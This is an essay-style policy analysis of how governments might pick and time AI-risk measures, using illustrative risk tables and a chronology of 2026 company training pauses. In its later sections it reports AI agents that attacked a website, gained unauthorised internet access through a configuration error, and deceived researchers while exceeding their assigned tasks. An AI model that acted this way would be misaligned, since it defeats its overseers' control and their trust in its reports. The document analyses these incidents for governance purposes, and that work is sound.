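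In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk but left it for later. He also told critics in the online discussion of the paper that, all things considered, he would not endorse considering only the interests of people alive today. Binder did consider humanity as a whole, and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, though he called any such estimate very speculative.

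In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) considers a planner who must choose how long to use an AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries a fixed chance of extinction each year. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose the extinction risk is 1% a year, life is currently worth 6 units, and each year of growth adds 0.1. Another year of AI then adds more than the expected loss of 0.06 (1% of 6), so the planner continues. As life gets better, people have more to lose. After about 40 years life is worth 10 units, the expected loss equals the gain, and the planner stops. By then the total chance of extinction has reached about 33%.

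The result depends heavily on how much people value extra income as they get richer. If each year of growth adds 10% less than the year before, the planner in this simplified version stops after about five years, with a total risk of about 5%. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones also found that this assumption matters a lot, and that the planner accepts far more risk if AI reduces deaths from other causes. Such models are easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's work to decisions about pausing, and later reported a coding error that had hidden cases where some pause was best.

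Jones's and Bostrom's models both allow extinction risk to rise in return for other benefits, so neither is designed to find the option with the lowest existential risk. A government that wants "the least risky option" has to decide first whether "risk" means the risk of extinction or covers everything people stand to lose.

### An example with four options

Suppose a government counts only existential risk and compares four options over the same long period. The table lists them from least to most intrusive, assuming the cap's terms make it stricter than the licence. All the figures are invented.

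| Option | Existential risk from AI | Other existential risk | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 10% | 3% | 12.7% |
| Licensing | 5% | 3% | 7.9% |
| Compute cap | 3% | 4% | 6.9% |
| Pause | 2% | 6% | 7.9% |

The other existential risk rises under the cap and the pause because they might concentrate power or delay help against other threats. If *a* is the risk from AI, *b* is the other risk, and the two are independent, then:

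> Combined risk = 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*).

For safety research, the chance of avoiding both kinds of catastrophe is 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3%, which leaves a risk of 12.7%.

The cap is the least risky option. Whether it is also the least intrusive option that works depends on the limit the government sets:

| Highest acceptable risk | Options that pass | Least intrusive of these |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Licensing, compute cap, pause | Licensing |
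| 7% | Compute cap | Compute cap |
| 6% | None | None |

With a limit of 8%, the government chooses licensing and accepts about one percentage point more risk than under the cap. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that means about 80 million more expected deaths, even counting only people alive today. Ignoring improvements beyond a threshold may be reasonable for a campaign against sugary drinks, but it is much harder to defend here. The government would need a good reason to think the additional freedom was worth the added risk.

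Only the cap passes with a limit of 7%, and none of the four options passes with a limit of 6%. The lack of a passing option would not justify doing nothing, which might well be more dangerous than any of the four. The government would have to look for other options, or choose the least risky of the four and admit that it had missed its target.

The pause leaves the lowest risk from AI, so a government that ignored other dangers would rank it safest. But its combined risk is no lower than licensing's, and could be much higher if the pause were badly enforced. If secret projects raised the risk from AI under the pause from 2% to 5%, the combined risk would be 10.7%, well above the 8% limit. Given these two possible outcomes, the government would need to be about 96% confident of good enforcement for the expected combined risk to stay within the limit.

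One consistent set of numbers is enough to prove that the least intrusive option that works need not be the least risky, but not that a compute cap is really safer than a pause. If the other existential risk under the pause were 4.9% instead of 6%, the pause would be the safest of the four. The increase from 3% to 6% is also large. At 0.1% a year, delayed help alone would take about 30 years to add that much risk, so the increase would require either a very long pause or serious harm from how the government enforces it.

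The choice also depends on the assumption that the two risks are independent. They might not be, since a war between two countries racing to build AI could lead to both a nuclear exchange and the reckless launch of a powerful model. If the smaller risk occurred only when the larger one did, the combined figures would be 10%, 5%, 4% and 6%. The cap would still be the least risky, but licensing would meet the 7% limit, so the government would choose it instead. Two officials who agreed on every figure in the first two columns could therefore still choose different options if they disagreed about whether the risks are independent.

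The government should also compare risks over a period long enough to include the end of the measure and what developers do next. If it compared risks over ten years and the pause lasted ten years, it would miss any catastrophe caused by the jump afterwards.

### Combinations of measures

None of the four options meets the 6% limit alone, but a combination might. Suppose that better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccine production would lower the other existential risk by one percentage point under any of the options. The figures would then be:

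| Option with pandemic defences | Existential risk from AI | Other existential risk | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| Licensing | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |
| Compute cap | 3% | 3% | 5.9% |
| Pause | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |

Adding pandemic defences brings the cap within the 6% limit and licensing within the 7% limit. Without the defences, only the cap meets the 7% limit. A government that considered only single measures would therefore impose the cap to meet that limit, even though licensing with pandemic defences would also meet it and restrict developers less.

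The ladder does not show this, because adding pandemic defences makes the world safer without changing the rung that licensing is on. Taxpayers have to fund the defences, so the package of licensing and defences is not less intrusive than the cap for everyone, and neither option ranks above the other in the partial order. But most people would probably accept a modest tax more readily than developers would accept a cap.

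The government cannot simply multiply the effects of the measures it combines, because they may overlap. In the first table, AI risk is 10% with safety research, 5% with licensing and 3% with the cap. If licensing and the cap worked independently, using both would reduce the risk to 1.5%, because licensing would halve the 3% that remains under the cap. But both might work mainly by stopping the same very large models, and then the risk could stay close to 3%. Measures that address different parts of the problem are more likely to add to each other. For example, licensing can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and better security can stop someone from stealing it.

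Winter and Bullock propose measures that they expect to place only negligible burdens on companies, including whistleblower protections, reports to the government, tests before release, voluntary security standards and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Each would be fairly mild if its burden were as small as they expect. Together they could help officials detect a dangerous model earlier and respond competently, but they would not keep it off the market unless someone also had the power to block it.

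The effect of strict measures may depend even more on what accompanies them. Gan models a policy in which a developer first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows its original schedule with only the compute it needs and keeps the rest on safety. In one version, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, from 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. These figures assume the AI Futures Project's pessimistic scenario and sufficiently productive safety research, so they are not forecasts. But they suggest that developers can make a delay far more valuable by using it for safety research.

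Safety research and monitoring may also help a pause to last. In Gan's example of two rival countries, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up by cheating if it began at the start of the pause. After two years it would need less than six, because compute keeps growing. After 18.9 months, the time needed falls below about 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If both countries carry out verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, but if monitoring costs twice as much as Gan assumes, the agreement isn't worthwhile even at the start.

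## When to move to a stricter option

A government can replace its measures later, so it has to decide when to become stricter as well as how strict to be. Upshur's approach of turning to coercion only after milder methods have failed avoids taking away freedom needlessly, but it works only if officials can see that a measure has failed and people survive the failure. A government can count hospital admissions after a failed alcohol campaign and try something else, but it may not survive the worst failure of a frontier AI measure to try another.

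### What waiting costs

Suppose a government tries three mild measures for two years each, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 2% a year. A strict measure would have cut it to 0.5%. These figures are invented.

At 2% a year, the risk of catastrophe under the three mild measures adds up to 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%, over the six years, compared with 3.0% under the strict one. This comparison is biased towards the strict measure because it assumes that all three mild ones fail and that strictness creates no new dangers. If the first mild measure had worked as well as the strict one, the government could have kept it, faced the same 3.0% risk and taken less freedom from developers.

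Officials could hardly tell these two cases apart by waiting. Suppose they think the first measure is equally likely to leave a yearly risk of 2% or 0.5%. The chance of two years without a catastrophe is 96% in the first case and 99% in the second. After two quiet years, they should still see a 49% chance that the measure has failed. Six quiet years would lower this only to 48%.

Smaller incidents are more informative. Suppose that serious but survivable incidents, such as a model escaping from a test environment, happen ten times as often as catastrophes. The chance of at least one incident in two years would then be 36% if a measure had failed and about 10% if it had worked. Officials who initially saw a 50% chance that the measure had failed should raise that to 79% after an incident. Nobody knows the actual ratio of incidents to catastrophes, but officials can learn something within months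 by studying incidents and test results. If they needed only three months to reject each mild measure, the risk over the six years would be 4.1%, much closer to the risk if they had started with a strict measure.

Assuming a constant yearly risk may also be too optimistic. If the risk were 2% a year during the first trial, 4% during the second and 8% during the third, the total would be about 25%. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control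 of them. Governments move much more slowly, as Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

A government could reasonably try a mild measure first against fraud or a limited cyberattack, because people can notice these harms and recover from them. It has much less reason to start with a mild measure when the danger is permanent loss of control over AI.

### Starting strict and relaxing

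A government could reverse the order by imposing a demanding licence or a low compute cap now and loosening it as evidence comes in. If the rule turns out to be too strict, the main harm is delay. That harm can be serious, since some people might die waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped to find, but humanity could still correct the mistake.

The capability limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 would work similarly. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the industry could raise them as safeguards improve and people become more capable. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the leaders argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

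One objection is that restrictions tend to outlast the reasons for them. Airports began limiting liquids in hand luggage after the police foiled a plot in 2006, and many still limited them nearly two decades later. An official who lifts a restriction gets the blame if a disaster follows, while the people who would have benefited from lifting it sooner rarely realise it. Companies that already hold licences may also want to keep a rule that hinders their competitors.

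A strict rule can also prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that would justify relaxing it. For example, a ban on training larger models would stop them from checking whether safety methods that work on smaller models still work on larger ones.

The usual way to stop a forgotten rule from surviving indefinitely is an expiry date, after which the rule lapses unless legislators renew it. But a renewal vote could fail for unrelated reasons while the danger remained. It might be better to specify the evidence that would justify loosening the rule, such as tests in which monitoring catches nearly every staged act of sabotage. The government should also loosen the rule in steps, starting with those that are easiest to reverse. It could first let developers train a larger model under supervision, then let the public use it while it runs on the developers' computers, and only much later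 allow publication of the weights, which can't be undone.

### Building the capacity to act later

A government could prepare to act quickly instead of choosing between strict and mild rules now. Winter and Bullock call this "radical optionality". They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also assume that governments will eventually have to regulate it to some degree, and that competent institutions take a long time to build.

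They reject both leaving safety to the market and imposing strict rules as a precaution. Companies want to avoid disasters that would ruin their reputations, but competition pushes them to spend too little on safety, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Precaution, in their view, gives governments little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. They instead propose preparations that taxpayers, rather than companies, would mostly pay for.

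Preparation can reduce the risk considerably. Suppose a government decides to impose the strict measure from the earlier example. If it still has to hire inspectors and write the rules, the measure might take two years to come into force, and the chance of catastrophe over those two years would be 4.0%. A government that had prepared might need only three months, which would reduce the chance over the same two years to 1.4%.

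However, preparation alone removes little of the danger, because the risk in this example stays at 2% a year until the government acts. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but a long quiet period looks almost the same whether or not a mild measure is working. They warn that a government that waits for unmistakable risks before building capacity will probably be too late. The same warning applies to one that has the capacity but waits to use it.

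They also say that almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly will be worth its cost, given how much is at stake. That would justify more than they want, including a strict licence, if the licence improved the odds. They could answer that strict rules might make the odds worse by driving development elsewhere, but the disagreement would then be about the effects of licensing, and the high stakes would not settle it.

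An agency with staff and broad powers may also look for reasons to use them. Requiring the agency to publish its evidence and letting companies appeal to a court would reduce this danger, though appeals could slow the agency down in an emergency.

### Triggers fixed in advance

A government can also decide in advance what would make it adopt a stricter rule. For example, a law could require that, if an approved tester shows that a model can break out of a secure system, every developer obtain a licence within 30 days to train anything more capable. Legislators would debate the rule before a crisis, and developers would know what to expect. The law would have to specify what to measure, who measures it, which rule takes effect and how soon.

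Jakub Pachocki's proposal of 22 November shows that even choosing a measurement is difficult. He asks developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). He gives the example of a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, but does not define the milestone or decide who would verify it.

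Perplexity has an advantage over a compute cap because it reflects gains from more efficient training methods as well as more chips. But it measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages. A trigger set a little beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have missed most of that progress. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's scores come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

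The main objection is that people can rewrite a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Dawson made a similar complaint about health officials who change the goal to suit the policy they want. A developer has the strongest reason to change a threshold when its newest model is about to cross it.

But some changes make a trigger better. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules as a model approached the highest level those rules set for cyberattacks. The changes OpenAI described at the time mostly added precautions. Forbidding such changes would be a mistake, so a law might let a developer tighten its triggers immediately but loosen them only after publishing its reasons, waiting several months and getting an outside body to agree. Legislators could still weaken the law itself,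 though they would have to do it in public.

### The voluntary triggers of 2026

Some AI companies' safety frameworks contain their own triggers. Anthropic had pledged in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

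This change is defensible, because a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But it also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, and leads are now so short that Anthropic may rarely be far enough ahead to pause.

The companies nevertheless paused some of their work several times that year. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then resumed this work in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still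 on hold at that point and restarted on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

One of OpenAI's measures worked almost as an advance trigger should. On 7 August, the company determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. It then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and kept many Astra projects paused until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than a month after the finding.

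Anthropic's first pause became public at the end of August. The company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). It temporarily halted reinforcement learning after agents in test environments acted on the internet without permission (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The halt applied only to the riskier training environments, and Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity evaluations (UA.News, *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month*).

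OpenAI's broadest pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said it cancelled the release because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done (Mint, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

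| Company | What stopped | Length | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Pause described as temporary |
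| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October, without internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in late September | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of a new base model | More than a month, disclosed in October | Delay described as over |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks from November | Still delayed, with a start planned for January 2027 |

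Anthropic made the October disclosure in documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company had wanted better protection against theft of its model weights. Anthropic said that no particular incident prompted the later delay, which it announced on 30 November, and that it would extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January. According to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. This is much shorter than the wait Amodei suggests for a law.

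These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes stop profitable work without a legal order. But most of them followed an incident that the company had already failed to prevent. The companies also decided themselves how much to stop and when to start again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

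Competition gives companies a reason to keep pauses short. When OpenAI asked for common standards, it cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause, and Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay its revenue and leave it behind its rivals. Investors may be less worried than the companies expect, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay. However, a single day's price can move for many reasons.

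When Amodei rejected a pause in November, he added that if Anthropic no longer believed it could build AI safely, "we would stop". But this condition depends on what the company's leaders believe, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had been met.
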